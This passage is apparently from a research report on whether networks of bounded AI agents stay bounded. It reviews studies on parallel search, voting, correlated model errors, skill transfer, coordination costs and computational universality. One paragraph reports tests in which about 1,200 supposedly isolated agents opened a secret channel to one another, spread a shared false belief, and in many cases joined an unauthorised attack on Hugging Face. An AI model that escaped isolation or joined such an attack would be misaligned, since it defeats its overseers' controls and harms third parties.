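On the node-classification task, solo agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, and teams averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. The formula puts the expected best of 100 solo agents at 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or about 82, and the expected best of ten teams at 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or about 92. The teams' predicted lead is therefore 13%, and their measured lead was 17%. The formula correctly predicted whether the teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It did worst where many solo runs failed completely or hit a ceiling, because those scores don't follow a bell curve.

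Teams did well because their members copied what worked. On node classification, one team averaged 79.0, while the best of ten agents working separately averaged 69.1. Agents tagged their forum posts with labels such as WIN and FAIL, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying seems to hurt large teams, which settle on one approach too early. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100, ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

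That comparison is less reliable than the main one. Wang and colleagues ran the larger teams only one to five times at each size, and in the largest teams the forum index listed only new and unread posts. Some of the loss may come from a forum that didn't suit so many users.

They also gave teams of ten a manager, which assigned the work and collected the reports while the workers had no contact with one another. These teams did worse than both the leaderless teams and the solo agents on all three tasks reported. The workers had to wait for the manager, and they learned of one another's discoveries only if the manager passed them on. The filter assistant has the same layout, with an orchestrator in the middle.

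All these gains depend on the scoring program. Wang and colleagues point out that without one, choosing the best team would be a problem in itself. Suppose one of the filter assistant's forty designs works, and the checker passes every good design but also one bad design in ten. About five designs will pass, of which one works. If the laboratory uses 400 searchers, about 49 designs will pass, of which ten work, so a design that passes still has only a one-in-five chance of being good.

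Even very crude exploration does well with a reliable judge. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) compared an agent that could write, run and debug code with repeated single attempts by the same model. They used 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site that automatically accepts or rejects each program, and spent up to $2 on each problem. The single attempts solved more problems for the same money at every level of difficulty.

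Dong and Shigida also give a rule for choosing between methods. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, the best method has the highest value of −ln(1 − p)/c. Suppose, hypothetically, that a single attempt works 10% of the time and costs 5 cents, while an agent works half the time and costs 50 cents. The single attempt scores 2.1 and the agent 1.4. With $2 to spend, at least one of forty single attempts would succeed 98.5% of the time, compared with 94% for four agent runs. The rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that a judge recognises a success for free. Without a judge, a programmer could not tell which of the forty programs to use.

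Exploration can also stall before the budget runs out. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same budget to a single agent, to four separate agents, and to four that could see one another's candidate solutions. Progress levelled off in all three cases as the agents' records of past attempts grew. On a programming-contest task, the agent team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30. Letting a stalled team continue for 30 more proposals per agent raised its best score by only 1.4%. Deleting everything except the best solution and restarting the agents from it raised the score by 9.2% for about 60% of the cost, though the three runs varied a lot. These agents did better in a series of short jobs than in one long one, which fits Drexler's picture of bounded services.

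Parallel exploration complicates the argument that each service improves only one ability. The same arrangement raised scores in geophysics, mathematics and computer security, using only what the model already knew about those subjects. Its gains were therefore limited to tasks that a program could score.

### Error detection

A checker that can test an answer, for example by recomputing a flow rate, can reject a bad one. When no test exists, a network can run the same question several times and compare the answers. This assumes that correct answers will agree and mistakes will vary.

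In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs without an error. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models nearly always failed beyond five or six discs. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, which saw only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. They asked for the move repeatedly until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other.

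Suppose a vote ends when one answer is three ahead, each vote is right 99% of the time, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the wrong answer about once in 970,300 steps. This is because swapping every vote in a sequence that ends with the right answer three ahead gives a sequence of the same length that ends with the wrong answer three ahead. The original has three more right votes than wrong ones, and the swapped version has three more wrong than right, so the original is 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the right answer is 970,299 times as likely to win. In general, if each vote is right with probability p and an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the chance of a correct decision is p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>). Raising that to the power of the number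 of steps gives the chance of finishing the whole task without an error.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong decision on one step | Wrong decisions expected in the whole task | Chance of no errors at all | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.2 million |
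| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.3 million |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds a third to the cost and increases the chance of success from 34% to 99%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting. GPT-4.1 mini made mistakes on far fewer than 1% of steps, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

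They also threw away any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The error rate rose to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens.

The instructions gave the model a strategy that made each step easy. It had to move the smallest disc on every other turn, and otherwise make the only legal move that left that disc alone. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (carrying out a plan) from insight (finding one), and this experiment tested only execution. In a smaller experiment, they let agents propose and vote on ways to break up a multiplication problem. With enough votes, the agents multiplied five-digit numbers without error. Voting still works only if the correct answer to each step is more likely than any single wrong one, so it can remove occasional mistakes but can't supply an idea that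 the model rarely has.

### Errors that models share

The voting calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one vote doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next. Suppose the model tends to prefer a wrong answer on one step in 100,000, or about ten steps in the puzzle. If it prefers the wrong answer by 60 to 40, voting until one answer leads by four votes will select the wrong one 84% of the time, and requiring a lead of eight raises this to 96%, so more voting makes the result worse. If the vote always goes wrong on such steps and they turn up at random, the chance that the puzzle contains none is about 1 in 36,000. The model would then almost certainly fail a puzzle that it would almost certainly solve if its errors were independent.

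Something like this nearly happened on move 10,241. The model received each peg as a list of disc numbers, with the bottom disc first. Some answers read the third peg's list from the wrong end, so they mistook disc 14 for the top disc and put disc 13 on the peg, when the top disc was disc 2. The system needed 18 votes to settle the step, compared with three for most others. The mistaken answers recorded the new position in two different ways, which helped the system by splitting the votes for the illegal move. A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected that move at once. Such code may have faults too, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the model.

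Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how well they can check each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models improve. As people rely more on AI to check AI, the remaining mistakes could therefore become harder for another model to catch.

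Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a vote. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. Under a standard formula, n voters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

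Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs and on a task of choosing the likelier of two explanations.

| Test | Vote of nine models | Best single model | Expected vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| Choosing an explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |

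Methods that gave more weight to the better models closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the independent one. The sentence pairs make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

Results on legal questions are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A network that always chose a correct member when there was one would have made about a tenth as many errors as the vote, but voting doesn't identify that member. Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's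 Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

Adding voters doesn't solve this. With a correlation of 0.1, which is far lower than any of these, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, its error rate settles at the proportion of cases in which a shared factor makes each member more likely to be wrong than right. Giving copies of one model different instructions may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt in a mathematics competition, in which some copies were told to start with small cases and others to work backwards.

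Voting is more reliable when there are many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that on open-ended problems the wrong answers may differ from one another while the right ones match, so the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes. Most of the measurements above come from questions with a few fixed options, where models can more easily agree on the same wrong answer.

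Discussion can lead agents to make the same errors. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's five agents debated the multiple-choice questions, they agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of them. Five copies that answered separately did so on 2.4%. For the filter assistant, a second check is therefore most useful before the checker sees the other answers, and recalculating the flow rate is more useful than getting another model's approval.

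### Transfer

The transfer service is the part of the filter assistant that comes closest to general intelligence, but "transfer" can mean either moving a known method or forming a new abstraction. The service would be moving a method if it found that dairies clear their membranes by briefly reversing the flow and suggested the same for salt water. It would be forming an abstraction if it worked out that milk, blood and seawater all clog filters when material settles faster than the flow can carry it away, and derived a rule that predicts which designs will clog, including designs nobody has built. Moving methods is useful wherever someone has already solved a similar problem, and forming abstractions might also help where nobody has.

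Recent experiments deal with the first kind. In most of them, an agent finishes a task and writes a "skill", a note or piece of code that explains how to do it, which other agents retrieve later. The most careful comparison, *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026), tested eleven models on 809 tasks involving phone-style apps, office documents and scientific data. The agent either wrote a skill after each whole task or divided the task into parts and wrote a skill for each part.

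Skills from whole tasks lowered the agents' average success by 1.2 percentage points when written as notes and by 4.1 when written as code. Skills from parts of tasks raised it by 1.9 points as notes and 0.5 as code. A note on how to send one customer's March invoice is little use for booking a flight, but a note on how to log in and search a calendar could help with both. The drop was sometimes severe, as with GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model that solved 27.3% of the app tasks without skills, 17.0% with notes from whole tasks, and 1.0% with code from whole tasks.

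Feng and colleagues also studied what makes a skill useful. They measured how closely each skill matched real tasks and how evenly its relevance spread across different tasks. Neither measure alone predicted success, but their product did. A useful skill has to be specific enough to help with a task and general enough to apply to others.

Other experiments range from large gains to clear losses. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes a skill for persisting with a web search, which the system developed on one set of search questions. The unchanged skill added 5.3 points on a different set. *Trace2Skill* (2026) reports that skills drawn from the work of a 35-billion-parameter model improved a larger model from the same family by up to 57.65 points on questions about tables.

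Skill transfer also often fails. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) tested skills written by one model and used by another, and a quarter of the pairings did worse with the skill than without it. The proportion was 13% for spreadsheets and for repairing software, but 47% for a simulated household. The models that were best at the tasks weren't reliably the best at writing skills for them. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that transfer can fail even when the subject stays the same. It refined a PDF-handling skill for one professional role, and the skill helped in that role but lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points in another.

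The gains are mostly modest and come from tasks that share steps, such as searching the web or handling files. These tasks use similar words and tools, so a search over the descriptions of skills can often find a match. Carrying a method from dairies to desalination is harder because someone has to notice that the two problems are alike, which most participants in the tumour experiment failed to do without a hint. The filter assistant removes the vocabulary of its field before it searches, which should help it find distant matches but also takes away most of what such a search relies on.

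None of these five experiments requires an agent to form a new abstraction. An agent generalises a little when it removes the names and dates from a finished task, but the result is a procedure it has already carried out. A test of the second kind of transfer would need problems that no existing method solves, in several fields that share a structure nobody has described to the agents. A transfer service that passed this test would weaken the claim that a service improves only one ability, because a new principle can help in every field where it applies. It would be hard to credit the network for the result unless the single-agent baseline failed the test.

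## Whether integration costs cap the gain

Recall, parallel exploration, error detection and transfer help a network only when their benefits exceed the overhead of connecting the components that supply them. If that overhead grows faster than the benefits, every network has a size beyond which adding another service makes it worse. A network of limited services might then stay limited because growing past that size would not improve it.

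### What it costs to connect components

Tokens are the easiest cost to count. In a debate, every agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and answers again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated how many separate answers the same tokens would pay for. With K agents and T rounds, the number is

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

where r is the length of one answer divided by the combined length of the question and the answer. Suppose the question and the answer are equally long, so r is 0.5, and the debate has two rounds. Five agents then use as many tokens as 20 separate answers, ten agents as many as 65, and 100 agents as many as 5,150. The cost climbs this steeply because each agent reads what all the others wrote. An orchestrator avoids that by having the agents report only to it, but it then has to read every report itself.

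Networks also lose time waiting. The filter assistant's orchestrator can't finish its plan until the slowest of the forty searchers is done. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits how much time sharing work can save. If workers can share a fraction f of a job, p of them can finish it at most 1 / ((1 − f) + f/p) times as fast as one. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, give the example of a job that is 80% shareable. Four workers can finish it 2.5 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can do better than five times. Even if 99% of the job is shareable, 1,024 workers are only about 91 times as fast as one.

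The remaining integration problems are information lost at handoffs, duplicated work and errors passed between services. For example, the retrieval service may omit the one sentence that rules out a coating, and two searchers may each develop the same design.

### Four kinds of team and six kinds of task

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, measured several of these costs at once. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, each combining a model, a layout and a benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every layout had the same instructions and tools, and the single agent could take more steps to make up for working alone.

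In the "independent" layout, agents had no contact with one another, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the "centralised" layout, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In the "decentralised" layout, agents debated, and the "hybrid" layout combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between agents. The table shows the relative change in success rate when two of these layouts replaced the single agent.

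| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

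Agents that debated did best on web research (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). The average change across all tasks and layouts was −0.3%, which obscures how much the results varied.

The two extreme results have simple explanations. A single agent analysing a merger searched news and company filings one after another and never got far into either. A team could assign the regulatory news, the filings and the effects on operations to separate agents, then combine what they found. Crafting a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft. The orchestrator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, but looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three had nothing useful to do.

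Kim and colleagues matched the reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per task, but a single agent averaged 7.2 turns of reasoning per task, orchestrated teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. A single agent therefore had about 670 tokens per turn on average, and an orchestrated team about 170. They also report that the single agent achieved 3.1 times as much success per token as the orchestrated team, although the two succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%). The orchestrated teams therefore seem to have used about three times as many tokens in total, so the matching must have left some out, perhaps the messages that agents had to read.

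The study's most quoted figure is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while agents with an orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times. These are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The effect on failed tasks was much smaller, with independent teams failing 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The independent teams also had no vote and no step for choosing the best answer, so their results are weak evidence about voting systems like the one that solved the million-step puzzle.

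Orchestrators did catch some mistakes. Answers ignored something already established at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% with single agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator. But passing work between agents also introduced new mistakes, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the more complicated hybrid teams.

### How far to trust the 45% rule

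Kim and colleagues concluded that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The reasoning is plausible, since a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement while coordination takes as much work as before. They derived the figure from a statistical model that predicts success from the strength of the AI model, the number of tools and agents, and measures of coordination such as overhead and duplicated work.

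The statistical model explained 37% of the variation in success on data held back from the fitting, or 41% with a different measure of the AI models' strength. A simpler version that used only the AI model's strength and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added about one percentage point. The term that produces the 45% threshold was only suggestive under a stricter statistical test.

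The benchmark averages fit the rule only loosely. Office work was well above the threshold but still improved when agents debated, and command-line work was well below it but hardly improved under any of the layouts described. However, the rule held for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with the software or command-line benchmark, and the statistical model picked the best layout in 87% of held-back configurations. It seems safe to say that a strong single agent leaves less for a team to add, but the exact threshold deserves little weight.

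A smaller result from Kim and colleagues bears on Drexler's picture of a large model directing many small ones. They mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web research. For all three companies, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator beat teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. The weak workers were general models, not trained specialists, so this doesn't rule out Drexler's arrangement, but it suggests that a strong orchestrator can't make up for workers that do the task badly.

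### Single agents with the same budget

Many studies compare a team with a single model that answers once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies shows that this comparison can be misleading. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a two-round debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a vote among the answers those agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate used extra tokens and lowered accuracy.

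In 474 of the audit's comparisons, the single model could also answer repeatedly and vote, or had a matched budget of some kind. Teams averaged 4.2 points lower than the single model and did not beat it in 74% of these comparisons. The gap was 5.1 points against voting and 1.2 points where researchers had matched a resource such as thinking tokens. Teams averaged below the single model in eight of the nine studies, and 2.0 points above it in the ninth, by Wunderlich and colleagues.

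The choice of studies probably makes teams look worse than they are. Six of the nine were designed as sceptical checks of earlier claims, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the studies aren't a random sample. He took only 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, all on software repair and command-line work, so the 80.8% gain in financial analysis is missing. But researchers who introduce a new kind of team have the opposite bias. One method scored 8.9 points above its inventors' baselines but 2.4 points below the baseline in a later audit.

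*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because teams and single agents had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as who designed a particular stadium and then where that architect was born. Tran and Kiela tested five kinds of team on four models and two sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy.

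| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Team working in sequence | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

The teams did better only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for a model to do any useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent did better on average, although the best kind of team nearly matched it at the highest limits. The single agents also used far fewer tokens, since they didn't have to reach the limit.

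Tran and Kiela explain the result with the same principle from information theory that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used, but apply it to handoffs. It implies that a perfect reader with the whole context does at least as well as one who sees only the messages.

Their records of individual questions show such losses. Of 1,175 questions tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the sequential team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The team's 72 successes came from looking more widely, since its reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other named things. Choosing the right answer whenever either method found it would have given 39% accuracy, compared with 33% for the single agent.

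Real models don't use their context perfectly, so Tran and Kiela also tested corrupted context. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better. At 70%, the sequential team was clearly better, apparently because working in steps helped it separate the useful text from the noise. Irrelevant sentences alone did not put the team ahead. A handoff can therefore remove noise as well as information. The experiment used no tools, so it doesn't cover a network whose parts can search, calculate or run tests.

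### A thousand agents for six hours

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) report much better results from much larger teams. The Microsoft researchers gave agents six hours to rebuild an existing program without its source code or the internet. The agents could run the original program and observe its behaviour, and hidden tests measured how much of that behaviour their copy reproduced. Every agent ran on GPT-5.6-sol.

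The teams had no orchestrator. Each agent chose a part of the program, announced its choice on a shared board, wrote the code, compared the result with the original and merged it into a common copy. Agents also used the board to record facts they had established and approaches that had failed.

A single agent passed 33.9% of the tests for pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A team of 128 passed 50.9%, and a team of 1,024 passed 55.1%. The average scores on five very difficult programs, including pandoc, were 19.3% for one agent, 20.7% for eight, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. Larger teams were also faster. The team of 128 passed 30% of the pandoc tests after half an hour, when only about 60 of its members had started, while the single agent was still below 30% after two hours.

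The teams had equal time, but the larger ones had far more computing. Zhan and colleagues started one agent every 30 seconds in the first hour and one every three seconds after that. On that schedule, the 1,024 agents could work for about 4,800 hours in total, 800 times as long as the single agent. The gain from each doubling also shrank as the teams grew. On pandoc, the seven doublings from one agent to 128 added about 2.4 points each, and the three from 128 to 1,024 added about 1.4 points each.

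A fairer test would also run 128 separate agents and keep the best program, or let one agent work for 128 times as long. But the longer run may not help much, because Zhan and colleagues found that a single agent rarely kept working for six hours, so they had to prompt it to look for more work whenever it tried to stop.

All the agents had the same instructions, but they took on different roles as the teams grew. In a team of eight, two agents that had chosen overlapping work agreed to divide it. In a team of 128, agents picked reviewers who had relevant experience and went back to them later. Among the 1,024 agents, some acted mainly as integrators who merged other agents' code. Agents with finished work contacted several integrators and used whichever replied first. These roles are part of the integration cost because agents merging code are not writing it.

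### Why the studies disagree

Tran and Kiela fix the total token budget, so each new agent leaves fewer tokens for the others, whereas the Agensh study fixes only the time, and each new agent brings its own tokens. Tran and Kiela's results are therefore more relevant to someone who pays by the token, and the Agensh results to someone with a tight deadline.

The comparison also depends on how much one agent can do with a larger budget. Tran and Kiela's single agents improved by less than one point between 1,000 and 10,000 thinking tokens. A single agent that has stopped improving leaves most of a large budget unused, so a team can use it without giving up much, which may be why the best teams had almost caught up at 10,000 tokens. Rebuilding pandoc also needs more room than one agent has. The original code is 4.9 megabytes, or roughly 1.2 million tokens at four characters each, and an agent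 in the experiment could take in at most 272,000 tokens at a time. Tran and Kiela's theory allows a team to win in this situation, when a single agent can't make good use of everything relevant.

The tasks differ too. Code that reads one document format is largely separate from code that reads another, and an agent can check either against the original program. The parts of a financial analysis are also fairly separate. The parallel teams that beat solo agents on 10 of 12 tasks had a scoring program they could call at any time. Crafting a wall, by contrast, takes a short chain of steps that depend on one another, and answering a question that needs four facts in order is similar. Teams do well where the work splits into parts that someone can check separately, as Bostrom expected of loosely connected collectives.

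### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), of Google DeepMind, model the trade-off economically in *Organizing Intelligence*. They describe firms whose members may be people or AIs, but the same reasoning applies to a network of services. The model separates competence, which is how well members do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. Greater competence raises output by the same proportion in a team of any size, while better coordination changes how large a team can usefully become.

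The main example from Imas and colleagues has two workers, a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer with the opposite scores. The job needs both skills, and competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, a kind of average that a low score pulls down sharply. Each worker alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. Together they average 5 for coding and 5 for writing, and the harmonic mean of 5 and 5 is 5, so their joint competence is nearly three times what either has alone, although neither has improved at either skill.

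Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". It depends on the members being good at different things. Two copies of the coder still have a competence of 1.8, so a network whose services are all the same model under different instructions gains nothing from this effect. A network of specialists may gain a great deal, but a single AI that scored 5 at both skills would be as competent as the pair of specialists.

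The model then asks how output per member changes with size. For a team of m members with average coordination y and competence L, it is

L × e<sup>1.75m/(1 + m)</sup> × (1 + m)<sup>y − 1</sup>

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the cost of paying attention to them. If y is below 1, it shrinks as the team grows. Output per member peaks where the two effects balance. Taking the logarithm of the formula and setting its slope to zero gives 1.75/(1 + m)<sup>2</sup> = (1 − y)/(1 + m), so the best size is

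m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

The last column of the table also follows from the formula.

| Coordination (y) | Best team size | Output per member at that size, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.4 times |
| 0.90 | about 17 | 1.7 times |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 2.1 times |
| 0.99 | 174 | 2.3 times |
| 1.00 | no limit | approaches 2.4 times |
| Above 1 | no limit | grows without limit |

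The formula for the best team size doesn't include competence, so a network of highly competent services with poor coordination should stay small. Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.97 makes the best team almost ten times as large, but each member produces only about 1.8 times as much. The last column shows a smaller difference because the formula also gives a lone worker slightly more output when coordination is better. At exactly 1, a team can grow without limit, but output per member levels off. Output per member keeps rising with team size only if coordination is above 1, which would remove the cap.

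Imas and colleagues think AI might pass that point, though people apparently can't. Copies of a model share the same training, can exchange their complete working notes and have no careers to protect. But the copies of a small model in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment seldom shared all their private evidence. If every copy gives its complete notes to every other, the total reading also grows with the square of the team's size, as it does in debate.

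Imas and colleagues chose the 1.75 and the scores for illustration rather than measuring them, and they call the formula "ad hoc". The rest of their paper uses more general assumptions, and they leave open whether and when AI's coordination will exceed 1. Their evidence that AI's coordination is still poor includes the results from Kim and colleagues, so the model doesn't independently confirm those results. They also cite work suggesting that adding agents yields about half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer.

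The same paper reports an estimate from Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI. In a September 2026 interview, he attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents, as opposed to the ability of single agents to work on a problem for a long time. This is one person's judgment, but Brown has little reason to play down his own field. OpenAI announced that month that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. If Brown is right, even a result like that may owe much more to each agent's ability than to coordination.

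### A ceiling or a falling price

Developers have only recently begun to train models to cooperate. *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". According to Imas and colleagues, agents trained this way easily settle into working separately. If developers overcome this, coordination may become much more efficient.

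Easier coordination can also spread mistakes. Imas and colleagues describe security tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. They sent 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the tests were scored. The agents did not correct this shared error, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

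More capable models have not, by themselves, made teams more worthwhile. Tran and Kiela tried successive versions of Gemini with no limit on thinking tokens. Both the single agent and the sequential team improved, but the team never consistently outperformed the single agent. Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents debated. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes from the current data that parallel agents mostly add speed and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly, though he accepts that this may change.

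Some limits would remain even if communication between services took no time or computing power. Amdahl's law applies because some steps can't start until others have finished. If the laboratory must soak a filter in salt water for a month before it can tell whether the filter clogs, a thousand searchers must wait that month too. These limits come from the task, so a single agent faces them as well.

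It therefore seems that better training and better ways of sharing work could reduce integration costs when work splits into parts that agents can check. These costs can explain why a particular network stops improving at a particular size, but they can't guarantee that networks of limited services will always stay limited. The most direct way to find out whether the costs are falling would be to repeat Kim and colleagues' experiment on each new generation of models, with the same tasks and the same total number of tokens, and see whether the best-performing team size increases.

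## Whether limits on the parts limit the whole

Even if each service in a network delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time, the network need not be bounded, just as a wall of light bricks need not be light. In computing, very simple parts can combine into a machine that can run any program. So if integration keeps getting easier, a defender of bounded networks can't fall back on the limits of individual services alone to show that the network is bounded.

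### From logic gates to any program

A NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Few components are more limited, yet engineers can build any finite computation from NAND gates alone. Feeding the same bit into both inputs gives NOT, which reverses the bit. Reversing a NAND gate's output gives AND, and reversing both its inputs gives OR. To compute any rule that turns n bits into one, an engineer lists the inputs for which the answer should be 1, uses NOT and AND gates to build a circuit for each that outputs 1 only for that input, and combines the circuits' outputs with OR gates. For the rule "exactly one of two bits is 1", the list contains 01 and 10, so the engineer needs two of these circuits and one OR gate.

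A circuit like this accepts inputs of one fixed length. Handling inputs of any length takes a loop and a memory that can grow. Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936, in which a controller with a short list of rules repeatedly reads a symbol on a tape, writes a symbol and moves one place. Some of these machines can run any program written on the tape, and any system with the same power is called "Turing complete". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that such a system may need unlimited time and memory.

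A language model with no outside memory can't perform universal computation, because its context holds a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary had two tokens and the context always held ten, there would be 1,024 possible contexts. A model that always continued the same context in the same way would return to an earlier one within 1,024 steps, then repeat itself forever. Real models have so many possible contexts that this repetition never matters in practice, but they still can't hold more information at a time than fits in one context. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that a memory the model can read and write removes this limit. With such a memory and the right prompts, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B could simulate a universal Turing machine without any change to its weights.

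Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, apply the idea to something closer to a network of services. They prove that no single transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length if its numerical precision is fixed, because on long enough inputs rounding destroys information needed for the answer. But for any program, some pair of these transformers can run it if they have a memory and a loop. One determines whether to stop, the other computes the next step, and simple tools write the result to memory. For a program that takes t steps, the first transformer runs at most t + 1 times. A single transformer with different prompts can fill both roles, so the extra power comes from the loop and the memory.

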